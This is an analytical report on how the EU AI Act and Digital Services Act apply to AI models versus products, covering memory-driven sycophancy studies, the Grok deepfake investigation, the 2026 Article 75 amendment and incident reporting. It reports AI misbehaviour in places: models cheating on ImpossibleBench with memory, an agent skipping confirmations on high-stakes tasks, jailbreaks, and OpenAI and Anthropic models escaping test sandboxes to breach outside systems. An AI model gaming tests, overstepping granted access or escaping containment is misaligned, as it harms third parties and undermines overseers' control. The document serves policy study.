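The notes contained only information from the conversation, so the information itself can't explain the increase. On the moral dilemmas, Mem0 added only 47 tokens on average. The researchers mainly blame the way the systems shorten a conversation, because the notes tended to keep the user's opinion and lose the assistant's objections. When the user admitted the mistake during the conversation, Mem0's rate on moral dilemmas fell from 42.1 to 6.9 per cent. When the user had been right, memory helped by correcting between 72 and 87 per cent of the moral answers that the model had got wrong on its own.

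Other models reacted similarly. Claude Sonnet 4.6 switched to the user's wrong moral answer in 1.6 per cent of cases with the full conversation and in 40.2 per cent with Mem0.

The three memory systems differ enough that testing a model with a substitute could mislead a company. If its chatbot used something like Mem0 but its tests used something like Zep, the tests would have missed more than half of the effect on moral questions. METR's results suggest that one coding scaffold can often replace another in tests, but a company using a substitute memory system would have to show that the substitute stores and retrieves information in much the same way as the product does.

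These conversations were artificial, but *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) found a similar effect with real ones. For two weeks, 38 students in the United States used a chatbot built for the study, sending an average of 90 queries each. The researchers then asked five models for personal advice, with and without a memory profile drawn from each student's chats, and measured how often the advice was too agreeable.

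With the profiles, this kind of flattery rose by 45 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 per cent for GPT 4.1 Mini. It did not change significantly for Llama 4 Scout or GPT 5.1. The group was small, and all of the chats were with GPT 4.1 Mini. Still, the results for Llama 4 Scout and GPT 5.1 suggest that memory does not necessarily make a chatbot more flattering, and that each company has to test its own combination of model and memory.

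Flattery is also different from the harmful manipulation that the Code covers. Neither experiment measured whether users changed their beliefs or behaviour, and a model that agrees with its user may have little effect on either. The results still make it harder for a company to argue that memory has no material effect on how its model responds to users.

Memory can also affect refusals, though the evidence is thinner. *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (2026) describes a user who asks how to alter a kiln so that it destroys identifying marks. The model refused without memory but treated the request as a creative project when it had memory, probably because the stored notes mentioned the user's hobbies. It refused again once the researchers' software added a safety reminder. A single case can't establish how often this happens.

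Agents with memory may carry a harmless instruction into a situation where it is dangerous. In *The Memory Trap* (2026), a user asked an agent to skip confirmation during a routine clean-up, and the agent later carried out high-stakes tasks without checking. No attacker was involved, whereas OpenAI had turned memory off in ChatGPT agent because of malicious websites. On ImpossibleBench, a set of coding tasks that a model can pass only by cheating, the stronger Claude models cheated more when they had memory. The experiments covered mostly one family of models, in fairly short scenarios.

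### Why a product test can mislead in both directions

A product usually combines its model with tools and scaffolding, which mostly make the model more capable, and with filters and approval steps, which are meant to restrict it. A test of the finished product measures the combined effect. The result may be accurate for that product but a poor guide to what the same model would do in another set-up.

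A risk estimate based on testing the product can be too low, because a user may get around the product's filter or a thief may run the model without it. The UK AI Security Institute has found universal jailbreaks for every system it has tested, and the answers it extracted were about as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards. An attacker may also have better scaffolding than the product. The institute's staff added nearly 10 points to a model's hacking score in two weeks, and a well-funded criminal group might manage something similar.

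Filters are still worth having. The institute needed 10 minutes of expert work to find and apply a jailbreak for biological misuse on one system, and more than seven hours on another released six months later. The models were different, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the filters, but the institute attributes much of the progress in this area to additional layers of safeguards.

Li and colleagues provide cleaner evidence that software around a model can reduce risk. They had agents try out new tools in a safe environment, write down what could go wrong and keep these notes in view during later tasks. The success rate of the split-up attacks fell by an average of 30 percentage points, without further training of the models. Bisconti and colleagues recommend human approval steps and filters on file changes for the failures in their benchmark, but did not test either measure.

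A product test can also give too high an estimate. Suppose a company tests its chatbot with a memory system like Mem0 and finds that it adopts a user's wrong moral view in 40 per cent of cases. A business customer that uses the same model through an API, without memory, might see this in only a few per cent. A product test would also overestimate the model's hacking ability in most customers' products if the company's product had excellent tools and theirs had none.

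A company that offers its model only in its own chatbot still has reason to test other set-ups, even though nobody can use the model elsewhere. Testing the chatbot is the best guide to ordinary use, but it doesn't cover theft of the model, a broken filter or tools added later. A test with strong tools and no filter covers those cases, but it would miss a problem caused by the chatbot's memory unless the company included the memory too.

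The company also cannot calculate one result from the other, so it has to run both tests. Gringras found that the same scaffold moved two models' results in opposite directions, and Jain and colleagues found that a memory profile strongly affected some models and hardly affected others.

### What developers report about their tests

In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, compared the Code's standard for elicitation with what eight developers had reported about their tests. It found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had described relevant methods, and it entered "Not Mentioned" for Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud.

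The three companies with entries had reported different things:

- Anthropic described tools and scaffolding for its cyber tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. For chemical and biological risks, it described tools, prompts improved after earlier failures, and versions of the model trained not to refuse.
- OpenAI reported tools and up to 12 attempts per task in its cyber tests of GPT-5. It also mentioned scaffolding and versions without refusals, but did not specify which tests used them.
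- Google DeepMind reported scaffolding for tests of hacking, AI research and deception with Gemini 2.5 Pro. It allowed between 10 and 50 attempts at each hacking task.

None of the three entries mentions long-term memory, although ChatGPT already had it at the time. Readers of OpenAI's report also could not tell whether a low score on a particular test came from a model with good scaffolding or none.

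A company marked "Not Mentioned" may have tested its model thoroughly but published little. The entries also don't establish a breach of the Code. Meta had declined to sign it, and the major Chinese developers have generally stayed outside it, as Bisconti and colleagues note. xAI signed the Safety and Security chapter, but only after it had released Grok 4, the model in the comparison.

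## Grok on X: a model built into a large social platform

According to SCL's *European Commission investigates Grok and X recommender systems* (2026), people have been able to use xAI's chatbot Grok inside X, Elon Musk's social network, since 2024 to write text, make images and add background information to posts. Grok's images could spread on X to millions of other people, whereas OpenAI's agent mostly showed its work to the person who had asked for it.

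### The images and the Commission's investigation

In December 2025, X users began asking Grok for sexualised pictures of real people. They only had to tag Grok's account in a post (PC Gamer, *EU investigating Grok and X over whether it made citizens 'collateral damage'*) or type a request under someone's photo (JURIST, *EU launches probe into sexual deepfakes on X*). The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit, estimated that Grok made about three million sexualised images of women and children in a matter of days (LexisNexis, 2026). *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites the same organisation's figure of at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse.

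X first limited the image tool to paying subscribers. It later blocked all users from editing images of real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis. In June 2026, dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician were still accessible on Grok.com, outside X, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026), which drew on a Wired magazine investigation. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company and by then the owner of xAI, put the legal risks connected with Grok at more than €460 million in a document for its stock-market listing.

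The European Commission responded under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms. It had already asked X for information about Grok in September 2025, according to the press release IT-Online reproduces. In early January 2026 it ordered X to keep all internal documents on Grok until the end of the year, according to The Decoder's *EU orders X to preserve all Grok-related documents through 2026*.

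The European Commission opened a formal investigation on 26 January. According to *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), the investigation mainly concerns whether X properly assessed and mitigated the risks of bringing Grok's functions into the platform, and whether X failed to first send the Commission the separate risk report that the DSA requires for functions with a critical impact on a platform's risks. The Commission also extended an older case about the software that selects posts for each user, because X was switching to a version based on Grok (PPC Land, *Europe confronts X over Grok risks*).

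The case was still open in early December 2026, and the Commission had apparently not issued preliminary findings, the formal step in which it tells a company what it thinks the company did wrong. This isn't especially slow for the Commission, which opened a case against Meta over scam advertisements in April 2024 and reached that step on 3 December 2026. If the Commission confirms such findings, it can fine the company up to 6 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, according to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026).

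In a separate dispute that doesn't involve Grok, the Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, partly because X's blue checkmarks could mislead users. Cook and Chan (2026) reported in *EU vows to defend its stand against X* that X and Musk, with support from the US government, have asked the EU's General Court to annul the decision.

### Who provided what

When a user asks for a picture, an assistant like Grok typically uses a language model to interpret the request and an image generator to produce the image. Software around these models takes in the user's post, applies any filters and returns the result, which X then shows to other people. EU law treats the models, the surrounding software and the platform differently.

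| Layer | Likely provider at the turn of 2026 | Main EU rules |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | xAI | AI Act, Chapter V |
| Image generator | xAI | AI Act, Chapter V, if it is a general-purpose model or part of one |
| Grok on its own website | xAI | AI Act rules for systems |
| Grok inside X | xAI or X's operating company | AI Act rules for systems; DSA, as part of X |
| The platform X | X's operating company | DSA |

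Data protection law also applies whenever a company processes photos of identifiable people. The Irish data protection authority and two British regulators opened their own investigations into sexualised AI images, according to Paul, Weiss (2026).

The Commission describes Grok as "developed by the provider of X", while The Brussels Times' *EU opens fresh probe into X over sexually explicit images* attributes it to xAI. Both descriptions make sense, because Musk combined xAI and X in one group in March 2025. But the AI Act assigns duties to legal persons, and the group includes several. In the court case over the €120 million fine, for example, the applicants include X Internet, X Holdings and Musk, according to the US Department of Justice's *United States Files Request to Intervene in Case Brought by X Corp* (2026).

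xAI trained the models and markets Grok under its own name, so it is most likely their provider. The version inside X is harder to assign, because X's operating company offers it as part of its own service. As in the earlier example of two sister companies, the group's internal agreements can influence which company has which duty.

If Grok's image generator is a separate model with its own pre-training run, its training computation counts separately from the language model's. The language model could then be above 10²⁵ FLOP and the image generator below it, in which case Article 55 would apply only to the language model. On the model-only reading, xAI could leave the generated images out of its assessment entirely, but on the in-context reading it could not, because the language model can call the image generator as a tool.

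Another reason for the Commission to use the DSA was that in January 2026 it could not yet enforce the AI Act's duties for models. Even now, the provider of a model from the same pre-training run as Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, may have until August 2027 to comply.

### What recital 118 leaves for the model

The DSA's strictest rules apply to services that the Commission has designated as very large, which means they have at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. Providers of these services must assess "systemic risks", which include the spread of illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections, minors and people's well-being. The term is broader here than in the AI Act because the risk does not have to come from advanced AI, or from any AI.

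X has produced three annual risk reports under these rules, and Vergnolle found that none of them assessed Grok. One report classified the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that X should have included Grok because each of its three variants is either part of X's service or a related system.

Under Recital 118 of the AI Act, which Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 118* reproduces, the DSA's risk-management rules apply to an AI model or system to the extent that it is part of a designated platform or search engine. The AI Act's "corresponding obligations" "should be presumed to be fulfilled" unless significant systemic risks that the DSA does not cover emerge and "are identified in such models". The purpose is presumably to save companies from assessing the same risk twice.

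Being built into a very large platform does not exempt a model from assessment under Article 55, partly because the presumption covers only the model's use within the platform. xAI also offers Grok on its own website, which the DSA assessment of X does not obviously cover, and the June 2026 images were on that site.

The presumption also covers only duties that have a counterpart in the DSA. The closest match is the duty in Article 55(1)(b) to assess and mitigate systemic risks. A platform's risk report can hardly replace a summary of training data, a copyright policy or protection of the model's parameters against theft. It is less clear whether the report can replace the model evaluation required by Article 55(1)(a). A platform could test its chatbot thoroughly under the DSA, but nothing in the recital suggests that a report without such tests would be enough.

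The DSA concerns risks from a platform's design, functioning and use, so it doesn't cover some risks from the model itself. For example, if a model can find weaknesses in the software of power stations, the risk would be much the same if X did not exist. X could still claim that its risk reports cover this, because the DSA mentions public security. Loss of human control over a model fits the DSA even less well. For such risks, the company still needs the assessment under the AI Act.

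The exception is also difficult to apply in practice, because it applies only when someone has identified an additional risk in the model, and the usual way to identify one is to assess the model. A company that relied on the presumption to skip the assessment would therefore never find out whether it was entitled to do so. The sensible approach is to assess the model first and use the platform's report for the risks it covers.

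It is unclear whether the presumption applies when a platform is subject to the DSA but leaves the model out of its reports, as X did. On a literal reading, being subject to the DSA is enough for the presumption to apply, and X's omission breaches only the DSA. The better view is that the presumption can be rebutted, and that a report that never mentions Grok is strong evidence that nobody assessed Grok's risks. Otherwise the recital would create a regulatory gap instead of preventing duplication. Recital 114 supports this view, since the duties for models with systemic risk apply even if the model is part of a product. In any case, a recital cannot override Article 55.

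Recital 118's presumption also counts against the model-only reading of Article 55. If the article covered only the model in isolation, a report on how a platform uses the model could not fulfil any part of it. The presumption makes sense only if the provider must also assess how the model behaves in a service. Supporters of the model-only reading could answer that lawmakers deliberately left product risks to the DSA. But this explains only designated services, of which there are 28, according to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*, and most chatbots and agents are not among them.

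### Meta AI and ChatGPT search

Meta has built its Meta AI assistant into Instagram and WhatsApp. Instagram is a designated platform, so the presumption could cover the assistant there. Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a Very Large Online Platform* reported that in October 2025 the Commission took the general view that large AI models could fall under the DSA if a designated service integrated them. The Commission has designated only WhatsApp's public Channels feature, not private messaging. The DSA assessment therefore probably doesn't cover Meta AI in private WhatsApp chats, even if the same model answers there. Meta would need a model-level assessment for WhatsApp anyway, so the presumption saves it little work.

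ChatGPT differs from both because the AI product is itself the designated service. The Commission designated it as a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026, after OpenAI declared an average of 159.1 million monthly users in the EU (PPC Land, *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users*, 2026). According to Schumacher's *EU puts ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under stricter rules* (2026), ChatGPT was the first AI chatbot to come under these rules. OpenAI has until about the end of 2026 to comply.

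ChatGPT's category is contested. *Between Search and Platform* (Lorente and Gardhouse, 2026) argues that ChatGPT is a hybrid because it searches the web but also, like a platform, stores what users provide, including the customised versions of ChatGPT they build. The Commission classified ChatGPT as a search engine, which leaves some doubt about how the classification applies to conversations in which it doesn't search.

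Recital 118 fits OpenAI better than xAI in one respect, because OpenAI is responsible for both the model and the designated service. Its DSA report could therefore cover how ChatGPT handles illegal content or election questions, and OpenAI could reuse that work under Article 55. OpenAI could not reuse the work for a customer's product that runs on the same model through the API. A report on a search engine also would not normally measure help with biological weapons, which is the risk OpenAI tested most thoroughly in ChatGPT agent.

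### Was the harm a systemic risk?

The harm almost certainly counts as a systemic risk under the DSA, which lists illegal content and gender-based violence among such risks. It counts as one under the AI Act only if it meets the narrower definition in Article 3(65).

Parts of that definition fit easily. Sexualised images of real people violate their fundamental rights, and three million images in a few days is a very large scale. X's audience gave the model the "reach" that the definition mentions. The Code's examples of possible systemic risks include non-consensual intimate images, so xAI, which signed the Safety and Security chapter, can't dismiss them without analysis. But they are not among the four risks that every signatory must consider.

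A systemic risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. According to *Recital 111* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, systemic risks "result from particularly high capabilities". But undressing people in photos doesn't require such capabilities, since many specialised "nudify" apps do it with much weaker technology.

The evidence also suggests that the harm Grok caused came more from missing safeguards than from unusual ability. According to internal documents cited by Vergnolle, Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, when Grok had tens of millions of users. A weaker image generator with the same lack of filters and the same place on X might have caused much the same harm.

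However, so many people may have taken part because Grok was easy to use, and that ease depends on how well the model understands language and images. Grok could take a casual request in any wording, apply it to whatever photo was in the thread and return a realistic picture within the conversation. The definition's mention of reach would also be hard to explain if a harm that depends on reach could never qualify.

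An experiment like those in the previous section could help decide this. Researchers could give Grok and an older image tool the same requests, using photos of people who had consented and with safety filters turned off. If the older tool succeeded nearly as often, the harm would not be specific to advanced capabilities. Until such a comparison is made, the stronger case is against calling the harm a systemic risk under the AI Act, because the capability was widely available and Grok stood out for its weak safeguards and its place inside X.

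xAI might still have had to report the images as a serious incident, if Article 55 applied to its model at the time. A breach of fundamental-rights law is on the list of such incidents, and the Commission counts indirect effects. But the Guidelines refer to a malfunction, and xAI could argue that a model which does what users ask has not malfunctioned. The argument would be weaker once xAI had told the public that it had blocked such edits.

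### The ban on nudification tools

Since 2 December 2026, the EU has been able to regulate tools like Grok without relying on the concept of systemic risk. The 2026 amendment to the AI Act added a ban to Article 5 on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. Khaleej Times' *European Union strikes deal to ban sexualised AI deepfakes* reported that negotiators agreed on the ban after worldwide outrage over Grok.

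In the amended text that Osborne Clarke reproduces, a provider breaks the ban if it intends its system to produce such material, or if the system does so foreseeably and reproducibly, without significant technical modification, and lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. An all-purpose chatbot can therefore fall under the ban even if its provider never advertised this use. A provider whose safeguards work reliably, and who fixes the gaps that users report, does not break the ban just because someone occasionally gets past them. A user who circumvents the safeguards can also break the ban, unless the use is purely personal, in which case the AI Act's duties for users don't apply.

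The ban would not have covered everything that happened on X. Recital 12 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) excludes realistic, partly nude pictures that don't reveal intimate parts. Many pictures of adults in bikinis would probably fall outside the ban, however humiliating, though other laws may prohibit them. For pictures of children, the test is the EU's separate definition of child sexual abuse material.

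The same recital lists safeguards at every layer. Developers can change the model itself by cleaning its training data and training it to refuse. Checks on prompts, filters on outputs and abuse detection belong to the system, and a procedure for reporting and removing images can belong to the platform. A provider that keeps control through a platform or website may also have to follow up misuse. Compliance with the ban depends on whether the safeguards work together across the whole product, even for models far below 10²⁵ FLOP. A good filter can therefore make up for a model that never refuses, whereas the systemic-risk assessment under Article 55 must also cover what the model would do if the filter failed.

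Fines can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Tech Policy Press' *EU lawmakers move to ban AI nudifiers but enforcement remains unclear*. In June 2026 a national regulator told the outlet that the EU had not yet fully defined how national authorities and the AI Office would divide the work. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union* notes that the amendment gives the AI Office enforcement powers over systems inside very large platforms. The Commission could therefore apply the DSA to X, the ban to the Grok assistant and Article 55 to the underlying model.

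## The 2026 amendment that puts model and product under one supervisor

Since 27 July 2026, the AI Office has generally been the only authority that can enforce the AI Act against a company whose product runs on its own general-purpose model. OpenAI, for example, now has the same supervisor for its models and for ChatGPT. The rule is in Article 75, as rewritten by the Digital Omnibus on AI, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. The Parliament adopted its position on the amendment on 16 June, the Council agreed on 29 June, and the EU published it on 24 July.

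### The old and the new Article 75

The 2024 text already gave the AI Office powers to monitor and supervise AI systems whose provider had also developed the underlying model. These powers were like those of a market surveillance authority, the national body that checks products on sale. The text did not expressly exclude national authorities from supervising these systems, although recital 161 explained that supervision should take place at EU level to avoid overlap.

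The new text from the European Parliament and the Council of the European Union makes the AI Office "exclusively competent" for these systems and extends the rule in two ways.

| Situation | 2024 wording | Wording since 27 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| One company made both the model and the system | AI Office has powers; national authorities not expressly excluded | AI Office alone, with exceptions |
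| Two companies in the same group made them | Not mentioned | AI Office alone, with the same exceptions |
| The system is, or is part of, a very large platform or search engine under the DSA | Not mentioned | AI Office alone, whoever made the model |
| Another company uses the system in its work (a "deployer") | Not mentioned | National authorities, unless the deployer belongs to the provider's group |

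The second row closes a gap for groups that train a model in one subsidiary and sell the chatbot through another. Under the old wording, such a group could have argued that the two subsidiaries were different providers and that the AI Office had no authority over the chatbot.

The 2026 amendment extended the AI Office's authority over systems with in-house models to cover groups and platforms. That authority already covered a single company that makes both the model and the system, although *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) describes the authority itself as a 2026 addition. Recital 31 of the amendment, reproduced in *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, describes the change as refining the scope of the Office's exclusive competence.

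### What national authorities keep

National authorities still supervise four kinds of system, even if the provider also made the model:

- systems related to products under the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices, toys and lifts
- safety components of critical infrastructure, such as electricity supply or road traffic
- certain systems that police forces, border authorities or financial institutions provide themselves
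- systems for the administration of justice

According to Recital 31, the exceptions are meant to leave responsibility with specialised supervisors where they already exist. They do not cover a developer that sells a bank a credit-scoring assistant built on the developer's own model. The AI Office supervises the developer in that case because the bank is not the provider, though the bank still answers to its national authority for how it uses the assistant. The fourth exception also leaves out systems meant to influence elections, although the Act lists them under the same heading as systems for courts.

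Even where the exceptions apply, the Commission supervises the model, because Article 88 gives it exclusive competence for general-purpose models. A company that puts its own model into its own medical device therefore has two supervisors, the Commission for the model and another authority for the device.

For very large platforms, recital 32 justifies the change on grounds of coherence: the Commission already enforces the DSA against the platform and Chapter V of the AI Act against the model, so it should also supervise the AI system between them. The platform's own risk assessment and audit under the DSA are the first step in checking such a system, but the AI Office can still investigate breaches of the AI Act afterwards.

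The recital also allows the Commission to use information from a DSA case in an AI Act case, or the reverse, only if the company agrees. For instance, X's internal documents on Grok from a DSA case could help the AI Office understand how the assistant works, but X could refuse to let the Office use them. The Office would then have to request them under the AI Act.

### The powers over products

Four new articles, 75a to 75d, set out what the AI Office can do about a product. The Office can ask for information informally or demand it in a binding decision. It can order the company to explain the system, give access to it and preserve data. It can also inspect business premises in the EU, copy records and question staff. If a company offers to change its product, the Office can make that offer binding.

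A company that breaks the rules faces the Act's usual fines. To make it cooperate, the Office can also impose a penalty of up to 5 per cent of average daily income or turnover for each day of delay. For a company with a yearly turnover of €36.5 billion, an average of €100 million a day, the maximum would be €5 million a day.

These powers include inspections of a provider's offices. Chapter V and the articles that enforce it do not give the Office that power over model providers. For models, Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) mentions information requests, evaluations, fines and orders to reduce risks. The Office can therefore inspect the offices of a developer with its own chatbot, but not those of a company that sells only API access.

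The Office must tell the company the subject and purpose of an inspection, so it could not simply use a chatbot inspection as a pretext to search for evidence about the model. Article 75a(8) allows it to use the information it obtains "only for the purpose of this Regulation". But the systemic-risk duties are in the same regulation, so that limit does not by itself prevent the Office from using what it learned about a product in a case about the model.

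National authorities keep a supporting role. If a national authority suspects that a product breaks the Act, it can ask the AI Office to look into it, and the Office must respond within four months. The Office must also notify a country's authority before taking a product off the market there.

### Does the systemic-risk assessment become wider?

The amendment does not directly widen it. Its 43 points leave Articles 51 to 55 unchanged, along with the definitions of a general-purpose AI model, an AI system and systemic risk. The three readings are therefore all still possible.

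The new Article 75(1) gives only weak support to the whole-product reading. It puts the Office in charge of "the obligations under this Regulation" in relation to these systems. A supporter could argue that Article 55 is one of those obligations, so the company would have to assess the system itself for systemic risk. But Article 75 determines who enforces duties that other articles create, and Recital 31 distinguishes the Commission's existing competence for models from its competence for systems.

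The lawmakers could easily have gone further, since they were already rewriting part of the next article, Article 56, on codes of practice. Instead, they removed the Commission's power under the 2024 text to approve a code and give it general validity throughout the EU. The Commission can no longer use that power to extend the Code's rules on tools and monitoring to companies that have not signed.

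The unchanged articles don't support the model-only reading, though. The lawmakers amended the Act a year after the Commission and its experts had published documents that take tools and use into account. They did not reject that approach, but their silence is weak evidence for any reading.

The amendment affects how an assessment is checked more than what it must contain. For example, a signatory of the Code might describe in its Model Report tests with a research scaffold that it considers "equivalent" to its chatbot. The AI Office can order access to the chatbot, see how its memory and browser work, and compare them with the test set-up. The 2024 text probably allowed this too, but the new articles spell out the procedure and remove the doubt about national authorities.

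The amendment helps less with a company that sells only API access. National authorities generally still supervise its customers' products, unless those products are part of a very large platform. If a national authority can't finish investigating a high-risk product because it lacks information about the model, it can ask the AI Office for help under Article 75(3), which the amendment did not change.

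### A hiring assistant, before and after

A company has trained a model with systemic risk and uses it in a hiring assistant, which reads CVs, searches the web for information about applicants and ranks them. A supermarket chain in France buys the assistant. Because the assistant ranks job applicants, the high-risk rules will apply to it from December 2027.

Under the 2024 wording, the AI Office could supervise the assistant, but a French authority that received a complaint might have claimed that it could too. Under the new wording, only the AI Office can act against the developer. The French authority still enforces the supermarket's duties as a deployer, such as having suitable staff oversee the rankings. If the developer also used the assistant to hire its own engineers, the AI Office would supervise that use as well.

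The amendment also changes where developers report serious incidents. If the assistant ranks women lower after parental leave because the developer's system prompt includes an instruction to penalise gaps in employment, that may breach fundamental-rights law and so count as a serious incident. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes reports about high-risk systems as an early warning for market surveillance authorities. The developer would now send its report to the AI Office, which must pass the information on to the authority in the country where the developer or its representative is based.

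The cause here is in the instructions, so the developer could deny that the model malfunctioned. But the office that receives the report also supervises the model. It can ask the developer to run the ranking again without the instruction, and if the women still rank lower, the model has probably contributed. The developer might then have to file a second report under Article 55.

The amendment does not change the systemic-risk assessment. On the in-context reading, the developer has to consider that its model will search the web, because the developer planned this use. It does not have to audit the supermarket's job adverts, and a biased ranking in one hiring tool is unlikely to be a risk specific to the most advanced capabilities. The high-risk rules address that bias through requirements for data, accuracy and human oversight.

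### The first requests for information

So far, the known enforcement has concerned models. On 24 August 2026, the AI Office sent requests for information to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026). Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that Virkkunen confirmed this was the first use of the new powers. The Commission asked about cybersecurity, safety and compliance with copyright law, and Virkkunen did not name the companies.

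In October, Virkkunen described requests on "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used", according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing a Euronews report. The last topic is the closest to a product, because OpenAI can hardly explain how it monitors model use without describing what it observes in ChatGPT.

It is unclear whether the Office asked about tools, memory or scaffolding in tests. The press accounts don't mention such questions, and answers about monitoring after launch would not show whether the company's pre-launch tests resembled the product. A request under the new Article 75a could cover the product directly, but none appears to be publicly known.

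Euronews reported that the AI Office had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's security incidents because it considered the documents they had volunteered insufficient. It isn't clear whether these requests were part of the August round or came later. On 24 November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) still listed the questioning of the two companies among the main developments.

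Alongside these steps, the Commission uses less formal technical compliance dialogues, which it calls the "first tool of choice" on its help site for companies and expects to intensify. But on 11 September its spokesman Thomas Regnier pointed out that it could also restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The Commission declined to comment when journalists asked which versions of the models were available in the EU.

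People outside the AI Office can alert it to problems with products. The European Commission announced a complaint tool for suspected breaches by providers of the AI systems that the Office supervises (*Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*). Mätzler also mentions a tool for whistleblowers and a channel for companies that build on other companies' models.

Staffing may limit what the Office can do with this information. The unit responsible for the model rules had 36 people shortly before enforcement began, according to The Next Web, and *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reported criticism of its pace and resources in October. The amendment gives the Office more products to supervise and requires the EU to provide "adequate resources", but leaves the amount to the normal budget procedure.

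### Draft rules for cases about products

From 12 October to 9 November 2026, the Commission consulted on a draft regulation for proceedings under Articles 75c and 75d. According to Rijo, the draft covers a company's access to the evidence against it, the protection of business secrets, and time limits for fines. The Commission planned to adopt the rules before the end of the year.

Under the draft, a company would see the Office's file only through outside advisers. This protects the secrets of competitors and other companies whose documents are in the file, but it could make a technical defence harder. In a dispute over whether a test scaffold matched a product, the engineers who built both may be best able to answer, but they would not see the evidence.

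The amendment gives the Office five years to impose a fine, counted from the day the breach ends if it is continuing. The draft lists six investigative steps, each of which would restart the five years, up to a total of ten years. For a continuing breach that ends in March 2028, the Office would have until March 2033. If it took one of these steps in January 2032, it would have until January 2037, and further steps could extend the period only to March 2038.

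These rules would apply to cases about AI systems. Fines for model providers have their own article, Article 101, so an investigation into both ChatGPT and its model might follow two procedures with different legal bases, even though the amendment puts one office in charge of both.

### When a test reaches the outside world

In several cases in the summer of 2026, the set-up around a model mattered as much as the model. In July, OpenAI's models got out of their test environment during an internal security evaluation and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026, *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*). In separate tests, Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to outside organisations, including three organisations in the case Euronews describes.

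*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) attributes the incidents to both a set-up fault and the models' own behaviour. Anthropic had told its models that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. The company also judged that the models had behaved badly by discounting evidence that their surroundings were real and pursuing their tasks recklessly.

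Article 55(1)(c) requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents without undue delay. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found that only the EU and China had adopted such a duty for general-purpose AI by July 2025. A company could deny that its model malfunctioned, as in the Grok case.

The Code leaves less room for that argument. Under Commitment 9, the deadline for a first report depends on the harm, and it starts when the signatory learns that its model was involved, directly or indirectly:

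| Harm | First report within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days |

A reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough to require a report, so a company can't wait until it has worked out how much of the fault lay with the network connection. The company must update the AI Office at least every four weeks while the incident is unresolved and send a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

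The company's report then covers the set-up too. Commitment 9 calls for the chain of events and an analysis of root causes, including the model's inputs and any safeguards that failed or were circumvented. In a case like Anthropic's, the company would have to describe both the open connection and the model's response to the signs that it was on the real internet. This applies the in-context approach after the event, because the report is about the model but would be incomplete without a description of the model's surroundings.

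act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that the Commission, in connection with its reporting template for models with systemic risk, makes clear that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. That should make it easier for a company to report an incident before it knows whether its model or its engineers were mainly at fault.

Some incidents may still fall outside the duty because they caused none of the listed harms. The legal definition does not mention cybersecurity breaches by name, although the Code sets a deadline for them. A breach can damage property or expose personal data, but a company may be unable to tell at first whether it did. DLA Piper (2025) reports that industry has criticised many of the definition's terms as vague or undefined.

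### Tests of unreleased models

A more basic objection concerns models still in the laboratory. Küsters notes in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that Article 2(8) exempts testing before a model reaches the market and that the reporting duty is tied to market access. OpenAI has described the model chiefly responsible for the Hugging Face breach as an internal research model that it never released, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

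The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory. An accidental escape from a laboratory probably does not count as such testing, even though the Hugging Face servers were real.

A better argument for a duty is that the unreleased model may have come from the same pre-training run as one on the EU market. If so, the Commission would treat the two as a single model, and testing the unreleased one would not count as testing before market entry. An unsigned article, *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*, names the released GPT-5.6 Sol as a second model involved. If that is right, and GPT-5.6 Sol was already available in the EU, the exemption would not cover OpenAI for the whole incident.

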